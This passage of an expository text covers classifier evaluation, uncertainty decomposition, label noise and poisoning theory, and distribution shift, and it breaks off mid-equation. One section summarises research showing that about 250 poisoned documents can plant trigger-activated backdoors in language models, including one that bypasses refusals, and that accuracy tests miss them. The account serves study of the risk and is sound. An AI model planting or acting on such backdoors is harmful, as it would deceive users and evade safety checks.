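If two labels are both defensible, choosing the less popular one is a smaller failure than misreading a clear case. Ordinary error rates count both the same. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose weighting each error by how strongly the annotators agreed. For a yes-or-no question, the cost of an error on example $i$ is

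$$c_i = \left|\log\frac{\text{yes votes} + 1}{\text{no votes} + 1}\right|,$$

and the *normalised excess cost* is the total cost of the model's errors divided by what it would cost to get everything wrong. Adding 1 to each count keeps the cost finite when the vote is unanimous. With ten annotators, an error on a unanimous case costs 2.40 and an error on a 6–4 split costs 0.34, about a seventh as much. Suppose that a test has 80 unanimous cases and 20 split 6–4, and a model gets one of the unanimous cases and four of the split ones wrong. Its error rate is 5%, but its normalised excess cost is only 1.9%.

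Real data can show a similar gap. On Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments that annotators judged for toxicity, a simple model had an error rate of 5.3% and a normalised excess cost of 1.8%. Most of its mistakes were on comments that annotators also disagreed about. On camera images of turkeys with possible injuries, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. The same idea works without votes if there is a threshold, since missing a blood pressure just above the cutoff for hypertension is less serious than missing one far above it.

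The new measure ranks models almost exactly as error rate does, so it rarely changes which model looks best. Its value also depends on the cost formula. An alternative based on entropy gives 0.9% on Jigsaw instead of 1.8%. More seriously, annotators' agreement doesn't always reflect importance. A coded insult may split the vote because only the people it targets recognise it, and the low cost of misclassifying it would then hide a harmful failure. Kang and Mussmann warn of this risk and recommend a diverse pool of annotators.

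They also used the costs in training, by giving costly examples more weight or showing them more often. Weighting reduced the excess cost by 14.5% on the turkey data but raised it by 6.6% on a set of plant photographs, and no method helped consistently.

### Splitting uncertainty in two

Researchers often divide a model's uncertainty about an input into an *aleatoric* part, which is inherent in the data, and an *epistemic* part, which comes from what the model hasn't learned. If the division works, developers can use it to decide whether to collect more training data, which should reduce only the epistemic part.

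The usual method needs several plausible versions of a model, such as networks trained from different random starting points. Let $\theta$ stand for one version, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the average of all their predictions. Then

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

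The *entropy* $H$ measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 for certainty and 1 bit for an even choice between two labels. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual versions, and the epistemic part, called the *mutual information*, measures how much they disagree. Here are three results for two networks that each read a figure as a 7 or a 1:

| Probability of a 7, network A | Probability of a 7, network B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
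|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50% in every row, so a single probability couldn't distinguish the cases.

### Why the split is in dispute

The equation always holds, but critics doubt that its two parts measure what their names suggest. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions. Suppose training has ruled out all but two models, one that predicts 7 with 100% probability and one that predicts 1 with 100% probability. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible. A third definition depends on how much training data lies near the input, which the example doesn't specify.

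The meaning of "irreducible" is also unclear. If a developer fits a straight line to curved data, some error will remain no matter how much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because this kind of model can't remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better kind of model could.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) trace the confusion to the use of two words for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, or the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training data. The average entropy in the formula is only an estimate of the last of these, and can be a poor one. They suggest starting from the decision the model will inform and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice. If the loss is squared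 error, this gives the variance. If every wrong label counts as one error, it gives 1 minus the highest probability, which is the expression inside the Bayes error.

The two estimates are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which many methods produced aleatoric and epistemic scores with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Some correlation is reasonable, since an ambiguous picture may also be hard to learn from. But the two kinds of score were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement between annotators.

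Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in safety-critical systems, saw the same pattern with five networks trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, didn't get systematically higher epistemic scores than the CIFAR-10 pictures. The epistemic score measures disagreement between the networks, so it is zero when all five are confidently wrong in the same way. Aldomà and colleagues therefore want a separate measure of whether an input belongs to the kind of data the model was trained on.

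A model's systematic errors can also be mistaken for noise in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show this in *Position*, a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, with networks that predict a number and the variance of the noise around it. If the true noise variance is $\sigma^2$ and the prediction is off by $b$, the network learns a variance of about $\sigma^2 + b^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and an error of 0.5, the learned variance is about 0.26, which is 26 times the true noise variance.

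In their example, the data follow a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise. All the networks smoothed over the wiggles in a similar way. The aleatoric estimate there was much too high and the epistemic estimate was low, although the networks had failed to learn the curve. A developer who relied on these estimates would not try to improve the model in the region where a better one could help most.

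### Learning ambiguity from disagreement

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reports a more useful separation. Its system, CREDENCE, derives the two parts from different predictions. It first predicts a few understandable attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food. Five small predictors estimate each attribute, and the variance between their estimates is the epistemic score. A separate component learns to predict how much human annotators disagree, and its output is the aleatoric score.

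On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.785 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best earlier method. The epistemic score had a correlation of 0.287 with the model's errors, up from 0.189 for a comparable ensemble. Dividing the reviews at the median of each score gave four groups with different accuracy:

| | Annotators likely to agree | Annotators likely to disagree |
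|---|---|---|
| Predictors agree | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| Predictors disagree | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The model did worst on clear reviews where its predictors disagreed, the cases where more training data should help. It did best on some of the most ambiguous reviews, so ambiguity alone was a poor sign that its answer was wrong.

Much of the improvement in the aleatoric score comes from training on annotators' disagreement, which the earlier methods didn't do. Without the component that did, CREDENCE's correlation fell to the same 0.356. CEBaB is also a favourable test. Over half of its attribute labels are "unknown", often presumably because the review never mentions the attribute, such as the noise level, and a model can learn to notice that. The highest correlations on two other datasets were 0.463 for hate speech and 0.198 for emotions. The evidence so far is that models can learn ambiguity as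 a separate quantity when developers have disagreement labels to train on, but results vary widely between tasks.

### Ambiguous questions mislead error prediction

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it doesn't know the answer or because several answers are right. Many systems for catching errors treat the variation as a warning sign in either case. One popular measure, *semantic entropy*, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. A model asked what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word may alternate between "anagram" and "dyslexia", which produces high entropy even though both answers are valid.

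*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six uncertainty measures on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. High uncertainty went with high error rates on clear questions, but on ambiguous questions the error rate was about the same whether uncertainty was high or low.

They then trained a classifier to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous, and used its output to combine two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. They scored the results with the *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 1 if the system rejects all the wrong answers before any right ones and 0 if it does no better than rejecting at random. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, where more than half the questions are ambiguous, and on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset with fewer ambiguous questions.

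| Dataset and measure | Uncertainty alone | With predicted ambiguity | With reference ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Adding information about ambiguity improved semantic entropy considerably, but the gain was small for a system that already combined all six measures. The predicted scores often helped more than the reference labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a graded score is more informative than a yes-or-no label. That hardly explains the mutual information result on TriviaQA, where the reference labels gave no benefit. The predicted score probably also contains other clues about whether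 the answer is wrong, so not all of the improvement comes from separating ambiguity from ignorance.

Ambiguity was hard to predict. For Qwen3-14B, the classifier ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one 73% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% of the time on TriviaQA, where guessing would give 50%. It gave the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous and a question about the number of lines in a sonnet a 44% chance. Yet this small difference helped cut the predicted chance of error on the Pac-Man question from 73.8%, which was too high, to 0.0%, which was too low.

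### What counts as an attack

The definition of an adversarial perturbation assumes that an input has one right answer and that the attacker's change doesn't alter it. Pavlovic and colleagues describe how someone may write a 7 that most other people see as a 1. Suppose a model classifies this digit as a 1, and an attacker alters a few pixels to make the model classify it as a 7. The attacker has corrected an error if the recorded label is the one the writer intended, but has caused an error if the label is the majority's reading.

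Adversarial risk includes ordinary error, so it can't be lower than the Bayes error either. In the example with a Bayes error of 8%, no defence could exceed 92% accuracy under attack when the test uses single labels, however small the budget $\epsilon$.

Majority labels raise that ceiling to 100% only if no permitted change alters the majority. Slightly darkening a few pixels may reduce the share of people who read a figure as a 7 from 51% to 49%. A model that follows human judgement will then change its answer and be counted as fooled, while one that keeps its answer will be counted as robust. The experiment with computer-drawn curves avoided this problem by recalculating the right answer after every change, but no program can do that for photographs.

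Testers who have label distributions can apply a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if almost no annotator would choose the model's new answer. Suppose an attack changes the model's answers on 30 of 100 pictures, and on 12 of these a third of the annotators had chosen the new answer. The success rate is 30% by the usual count and 18% by the stricter one. Ideally, the annotators would label the altered pictures, since the attack may also have changed what people see.

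## Wrong labels and poisoned training data

An attacker can alter a model's training data, and accidents also damage it, mostly by leaving wrong labels. Learning theory describes both kinds of damage with the same mathematics, and who or what chooses the damaged examples often matters more than their share of the data. A learning algorithm can average out random mistakes in almost half of its labels, but an adversary who controls a few per cent of the examples can impose a minimum error rate that no amount of extra data removes.

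### Five models of damaged data

The classic results concern tasks with two labels, such as telling a 1 from a 7. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give the example of a new customs official who learns to recognise smugglers during a period of thorough searches. The official might settle for a rule that is right about at least 80% of travellers, and want to be 98% sure of ending up with one. In general, a learning algorithm must find, with high probability, a rule whose error rate on *clean* data is below a target $\epsilon$, whatever the distribution of inputs. (Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted error rate, not a perturbation budget.)

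Theorists have described many ways in which training data can go wrong. These five run from blind chance to a well-informed attacker, and in each of them $\eta$ is the noise rate:

- **Random classification noise.** Each label flips with the same probability $\eta$, independently of everything else. The inputs stay as they were, and there is no adversary.
- **Massart noise.** Again only labels flip, and independently, but the probability depends on the input, up to a ceiling below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, considers this more realistic, because human experts find some inputs harder to label than others.
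- **Agnostic noise.** An adversary replaces the correct labelling rule with another that differs from it on at most a share $\eta$ of inputs. Only labels change, and the adversary must commit to the new rule before seeing any of the training examples.
- **Malicious noise.** Chance picks out a share $\eta$ of the examples, and an adversary may replace each of them, input and label together, with anything. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of inputs and the current state of the learning algorithm, but not which honest examples will come later.
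- **Nasty noise.** The adversary sees the whole clean dataset first, then chooses which share $\eta$ of the examples to replace.

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by whether the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Malicious noise counts as noise because the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples, while nasty noise counts as poisoning because the adversary picks the examples.

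The name "malicious" is slightly misleading, because Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, were also thinking of faulty teachers, unreliable communication lines and hardware faults. Such faults may be rare, but they can corrupt data unpredictably, so Kearns and Li chose to assume the worst case rather than a convenient pattern of errors.

### Averaging out random flips

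Suppose that a rule has a true error rate $r$, and that random noise flips each label with probability $\eta$. The rule disagrees with a recorded label in two situations: the rule is wrong and the label is right, with probability $(1-\eta)r$, or the rule is right and the label is wrong, with probability $\eta(1-r)$. The total is

$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,r.$$

With 30% of labels flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them, a rule with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 32%, and one with 10% disagrees with 34%. The ranking is the same as on clean data, so an algorithm can pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. This works at any noise rate below one half. At one half, the labels contain no information.

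The price is a larger sample. Noise shrinks the gap between good and bad rules by the factor $1-2\eta$, and detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples. For $N$ candidate rules and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, Diochnos proves that this many examples are enough:

$$m = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

For a million candidate rules, an error target of 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives:

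| Labels flipped | Gap between a perfect rule and one with 5% error | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 24,000 |
| 30% | 2 points | 96,000 |
| 45% | 0.5 points | 1.5 million |
| 49% | 0.1 points | 38 million |

Without noise, about 370 examples would be enough, because the algorithm could discard any rule after a single disagreement. The figures in the table are upper limits. Sharper analyses give lower figures, but the number of examples needed still grows as the noise rate approaches one half. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take an impractical amount of computing, even for some very simple kinds of rule.

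The same averaging works for a single label. Suppose that someone copies a label 25 times and each copy flips with probability 30%. On average 7.5 copies are wrong, but the majority is wrong only if at least 13 are:

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{25-k} \approx 0.0175.$$

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to under 2%. If each copy flips with probability 45%, the majority is wrong 31% of the time, and it takes about 440 copies to get the error back under 2%.

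An attacker can defeat the majority vote with no more wrong labels than random noise produces. If 100 pictures have 25 labels each, random flips at 30% spoil about 750 of the 2,500 labels, but only about two pictures end up with the wrong majority. An attacker who can choose which 750 labels to flip can give 57 pictures the wrong majority by flipping 13 labels on each.

Diochnos proves a similar result for a learning algorithm that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. In the example, the inputs fall into many small groups, and the rule assigns one label to each group. An attacker who may alter slightly more than 5% of the labels can make altered labels outnumber unaltered ones in groups that make up 10% of the data, so the algorithm learns the wrong label for all of those groups.

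The damage here comes from the adversary's freedom to choose where to place errors. Diochnos also describes an adversary who can flip only labels selected at random, but may leave any of them alone. This adversary can do no more harm than random noise that flips all the selected labels, because each label left alone reduces the correct rule's disagreements with the data by one and any other rule's by at most one.

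Massart noise falls in between. The correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels, but noise can change how the other rules rank. Suppose that one rule errs on 4% of inputs, all of them hard cases whose labels flip 45% of the time, and another errs on 2%, all easy cases with reliable labels. The first rule's errors add only $0.04 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.45) = 0.004$, or 0.4 percentage points, of expected disagreement, while the second rule's errors add 2 points, so the rule with more errors appears more accurate. Developers who compare two imperfect models on human labels could misrank them in the same way.

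### The limit on malicious examples

Kearns and Li proved that if the malicious noise rate is $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ or higher, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\epsilon$, however many examples it gets. For a target error rate of 5%, that noise rate is about 4.8%.

The proof, which Diochnos gives in a modern form, shows how an adversary can make two possible worlds look the same. Suppose that 95% of the figures on envelopes are ordinary 7s and 5% have a bar through the stem. In one world the barred figure means 7, and in the other it means 1. Whichever is true, the adversary uses every opportunity to submit a barred figure with the wrong label. If 1,000 of 21,000 training examples come from the adversary, the algorithm receives:

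- 19,000 honest ordinary 7s
- 1,000 honest barred figures with the right label
- 1,000 planted barred figures with the wrong label

The learner's data contains the barred figure a thousand times with the label 7 and a thousand times with the label 1. The counts would be the same in the other world, so the learner cannot tell from the data which world it is in. A longer list would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. If the learner settles on the wrong meaning, it mislabels 5% of all figures and misses the target.

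The adversary planted 1,000 of the 21,000 examples here, or 4.8%. In general, the two labels balance when the honest rare examples are as common as the planted ones, so $(1-\eta)\epsilon = \eta$ and $\eta = \epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. An adversary with more opportunities than this can return honest examples for the rest. Random label flips at 4.8% would have done almost no harm, because the barred figure would still have the right label 20 times as often as the wrong one.

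Some sources give a higher limit, $2\epsilon/(1+2\epsilon)$, which is 9.1% for a 5% target. The lower limit is for rules that always give the same answer to the same input, while *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* uses the higher one for rules that may answer at random. If the sorting machine tosses a coin for every barred figure, it gets half of them wrong in either world, so its overall error is 2.5% instead of a possible 5%. Kearns and Li remarked that their results also held for randomised rules, but the later work shows that the lower limit does not hold for them.

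### What randomised predictions gain

Deciding by coin toss is easy when only one input is in doubt. With many overlapping rules and inputs, an algorithm has to work out where to hedge and by how much. In 1999, researchers knew how to do this perfectly only with an enormous sample. With a reasonable one, they could cut the error of the best fixed rule by just a seventh. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gives an algorithm that cuts that error by half, the most possible, using only a moderate number of examples.

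Blanc's algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of candidate rules and turns it into a probability for each label. At every step, it finds the candidate for which its current predictions would be worst if that candidate were the true rule, and gives that candidate more weight. It stops when the predictions would not be bad under any candidate. The final predictions are confident where the mixture mostly agrees and close to even odds where it is split.

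Blanc also found the best possible errors for the other two adversarial models. These assume unlimited data and the worst adversary:

| Type of noise | Best fixed rule | Best randomised predictions | With $\eta$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ | 10% falls to 5% |
| Malicious | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 5.3% falls to 2.6% |
| Nasty | $2\eta$ | $1.5\,\eta$ | 10% falls to 7.5% |
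| Nasty, distribution of inputs known | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ | 10% falls to 5% |

For a fixed rule, the agnostic adversary does more damage than the malicious one at the same rate, although it can change only labels. It can flip half the labels in a group that makes up 10% of the inputs, and each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a false one. The malicious adversary can replace only randomly chosen examples, which are mostly common ones. The rare group's correct examples therefore remain, and the adversary must plant an equal number of false ones.

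If developers have a trustworthy collection of unlabelled inputs, they can compare it with the training set and notice that some kinds of input have become suspiciously common. As the last row of the table shows, this is enough to lower the best possible error under nasty noise from 7.5% to 5%.

Randomising reduces error on average, which doesn't help the person whose letter depends on the coin toss. The higher minimum errors for fixed rules depend on a single input that appears repeatedly, like the barred figure. Where no single input is common, as with photographs, Blanc shows that the random predictions can be turned into a fixed rule with about the same error. No algorithm is best against every adversary, but the one designed for malicious noise also has an error of at most about $1.5\,\eta$ under the agnostic and nasty models, which is still better than any guarantee for fixed rules.

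### The value of seeing the data first

A nasty adversary sees the whole training set before choosing what to corrupt, so it is at least as dangerous as a malicious one. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked how much this extra knowledge helps the adversary against algorithms that must finish in a reasonable time. It helps little if the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs. In that case, any class of rules that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with somewhat higher error.

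The result is very different for algorithms designed for one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient algorithm can learn some tasks with a given rate of malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm can learn them with a hundredth or a thousandth of that rate of nasty noise. The tasks in the proof are artificial, so it shows that such a gap is possible but not that it is common.

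One reason for the difference is that a malicious adversary can leave traces. If the same input appears with both labels, at least one of the two examples must have come from the adversary, and an algorithm can use such pairs to learn about the adversary's behaviour. Blanc and colleagues show that for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the nasty adversary's advantage shrinks to a factor of about two in the noise rate.

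Practical algorithms took a long time to get near the Kearns and Li limit, even for linear classifiers. An early general method could guarantee success only if the malicious rate was below about $\epsilon/d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For MNIST pictures, with 784 pixels, that is hundreds of times stricter than the limit. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, analysed an algorithm that tolerates a rate proportional to $\epsilon$ itself and needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. It works in rounds:

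1. Keep the examples that lie close to the current decision boundary.
2. Give less weight to examples that make the data look more spread out than clean data could be.
3. Fit a new boundary to the weighted examples, then repeat with a narrower band.

The guarantee requires the clean inputs to follow a smooth, single-peaked distribution, such as the bell curve. Planted examples stand out only because the algorithm can assume how clean data is distributed. Nobody has a comparable description of the distribution of photographs or web text.

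### Wrong labels in real datasets

Standard datasets contain many wrong labels even when no one has tampered with them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked online workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. It is not always clear whether a label is wrong or annotators could reasonably disagree about it, but many of the errors were obvious.

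Early experiments suggested that neural networks could cope with far more than this. In 2017, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that a network trained on MNIST digits was still more than 90% accurate when its training data had 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. This is consistent with the theory, because the correct label is still the most common one. With ten classes, a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so the correct label makes up $11/101$ of the total, or 10.9%, and each wrong label makes up 9.9%. With enough data, a network can learn from this small difference. They also found that more noise requires more data, as the theory predicts.

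*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard networks can fit a training set perfectly even when every label is random. An inability to learn wrong labels therefore doesn't explain why networks tolerate noise, and a network that trains for long enough on a small noisy dataset can memorise the mistakes.

Real labelling mistakes are also harder to deal with than random ones. Annotators tend to confuse similar classes, such as related breeds of dog, and if most of them make the same mistake on the same kind of picture, extra data reinforces it. Errors in test sets cause correct predictions to be marked as wrong, which can distort comparisons between models. Northcutt and colleagues found that a small ImageNet network would outperform a larger one when scored against corrected labels if mislabelled pictures were only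 moderately more common.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Language models train on huge amounts of web text, to which almost anyone can contribute. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, so poisoning would get harder as models grew and trained on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data.

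They studied *backdoors*, in which a model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, the trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

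They measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the *perplexity* of the models' output, which is how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

| Model | Usual amount of training text | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
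| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not weaken the effect. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes, once they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

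Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly different.

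Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned examples in the main experiment, so the minimum needed to make a model produce gibberish could be anywhere between 100 and 250, and a subtler behaviour might need more than 250. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Models much larger than 13 billion parameters could also behave differently, although nothing in the results suggests that size alone protects them.

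### Why the results do not conflict

A network can still be accurate when most of its training labels are wrong, yet poisoning 0.00016% of the training data can plant a backdoor in a language model. The two results use different measures of harm. Studies of random noise measure accuracy over all ordinary inputs, while a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a model that fails on every such prompt adds only one error per million prompts.

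*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) makes the same distinction within the theory of poisoning. Classic work, including Kearns and Li's, considers an adversary who wants to raise the overall error rate. In a *targeted* attack, the adversary wants errors on particular inputs and may not care about the rest.

The Kearns and Li argument does not rule out a backdoor. Under it, an adversary with a very small share of the data could still control the answers to an equally small share of inputs. This hardly matters for ordinary accidents, because the affected inputs seldom occur, but an attacker can produce them at will by typing the trigger.

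The majority vote suggests why clean data offers so little protection. Random mistakes scatter over the whole dataset, and correct examples of the same kind outvote them. But if the trigger never appears in the clean text, all 250 votes on what should follow it come from poisoned examples, and another 100 billion tokens of clean text add no opposing votes. This is only an analogy, since a language model doesn't count votes and later clean training did weaken one of the backdoors, but it fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

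Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to find a backdoor. Even a million prompts drawn from everyday use will probably not include the trigger, so the poisoned model will score as well as a clean one.

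## Kinds of distribution shift and how to measure them

A model that learned from clean, correctly labelled data can still become less accurate after release, because the world changes. For example, a hospital's patients get older, a virus mutates, or a government rewrites the rules for a benefit. These changes need different fixes, so developers want to know which one caused a loss of accuracy. The data alone often can't show which one did, and the answer then depends on the developers' assumptions.

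### Two ways to write the same distribution

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

The three standard kinds of shift each change one of these factors:

- *Covariate shift* changes the mix of inputs, $P(x)$, but leaves $P(y \mid x)$ alone. A retirement home opens near a clinic, so the clinic sees more old people, but people of any given age are as likely to be ill as before.
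- *Label shift* changes the mix of labels, $P(y)$, but leaves $P(x \mid y)$ alone. In winter more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer.
- *Concept shift* changes $P(y \mid x)$, the relation of label to input. A house price that buyers called high ten years ago seems ordinary now.

A single shift can fit two of these definitions. Suppose that 90% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of all patients have flu, the probability that a patient with a fever has flu is $0.045/(0.045 + 0.095)$, or 32%. If 30% have flu, the probability rises to 79%. Fever is as common as before within each group, so this is label shift, but $P(y \mid x)$ has changed as well.

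If developers know that only the share of flu cases, $\pi$, has changed, they can calculate the new share without any diagnoses. The share of patients with a fever is $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, so a fever rate of 34% implies that $\pi$ is 30%. But another infection that causes fever would also raise the rate and make the calculation wrong.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) relates these assumptions to the direction of cause. If the inputs cause the label and an outside change affects only the inputs, the result is covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, as flu causes fever, and the change affects only the label, the result is label shift. But Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) write in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three kinds.

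### One loss, two explanations

Suppose a model predicts which patients will need hospital treatment. It is right about 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. At first 80% of the patients are younger, so its accuracy is $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 80 = 92\%$. Then two things happen. The mix moves to 40% younger and 60% older, which is covariate shift, and a change in treatment lowers the model's accuracy on older patients to 70%, which is concept shift. Accuracy ends at 80%, a loss of 12 points, but the share of the blame that each change gets depends on which one the developers consider first:

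| Order | Accuracy at each step | Loss from the new mix | Loss from the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 92%, 86%, 80% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Relation first | 92%, 90%, 80% | 10 points | 2 points |

The new mix alone lowers the score by 6 points, and the changed relation alone lowers it by 2. The other 4 points can't be assigned to a single cause because they are lost only when both changes happen. Poor predictions for older patients lower the score more when there are more older patients.

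The order matters in practice because some diagnostic procedures fix it in advance. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes one for credit scoring. It first checks how much of a model's decline a change in the mix of borrowers can explain, then how much covariate shift can explain, and attributes the rest to the model itself. In the patient example, such a procedure would attribute 6 points to the model, while the opposite order would attribute 2. Averaging the two orders gives 8 points for the mix and 4 for the relation. These averages are *Shapley values*, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

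### Importance weighting

If only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can estimate the new accuracy from old labelled data. *Importance weighting* gives each old example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

where $P$ is the old distribution and $Q$ the new one. In the patient example it works like this:

1. Younger patients fell from 80% to 40% of the total, so each old record of a younger patient gets the weight $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.
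2. Older patients rose from 20% to 60%, so each of their records gets the weight $0.6/0.2 = 3$.
3. The weighted accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 3 \times 80 = 86\%$.

This is the correct accuracy after the change of mix, and calculating it requires no new labels. Developers can also use the weights in training, so that examples from older patients count more. But the weights don't correct for concept shift. After the change in treatment, the method still gives 86%, although the true accuracy is 80%.

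With dozens of variables, developers can't count how common each combination is, but they can train a second model, a *domain classifier*, to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, it should assign a probability of $0.6/(0.2+0.6) = 0.75$ to an older patient coming from the new data. That is odds of 3 to 1, so the weight for older patients is 3.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable, because a few records then largely determine the result. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, estimates how many unweighted records would give the same precision. With the weights above, it is about 500 for 1,000 old records. If older patients had made up only 1% of the old data, each of their records would need a weight of 60, and the effective sample size for 1,000 records would be about 28.

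If the old data contained no older patients, the method would fail. It would have no records of them to weight, so the estimate would be 95%, the accuracy on younger patients. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 38% to 98%, depending on how the model handled the 60% of patients it had never been tested on. Statisticians call the set of inputs that can occur under a distribution its *support*, and importance weighting works only if the old support covers the new one.

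### Comparing errors on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing between the two orders by comparing the old and new relations on inputs that are common in both datasets. They define a shared distribution $S$ whose density is proportional to

$$\frac{P(x)\,Q(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}.$$

This is large only where both $P$ and $Q$ are. In the patient example, $S$ has 64% younger patients and 36% older ones. If $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ are the model's error rates on input $x$ before and after the shift, the total increase in error is

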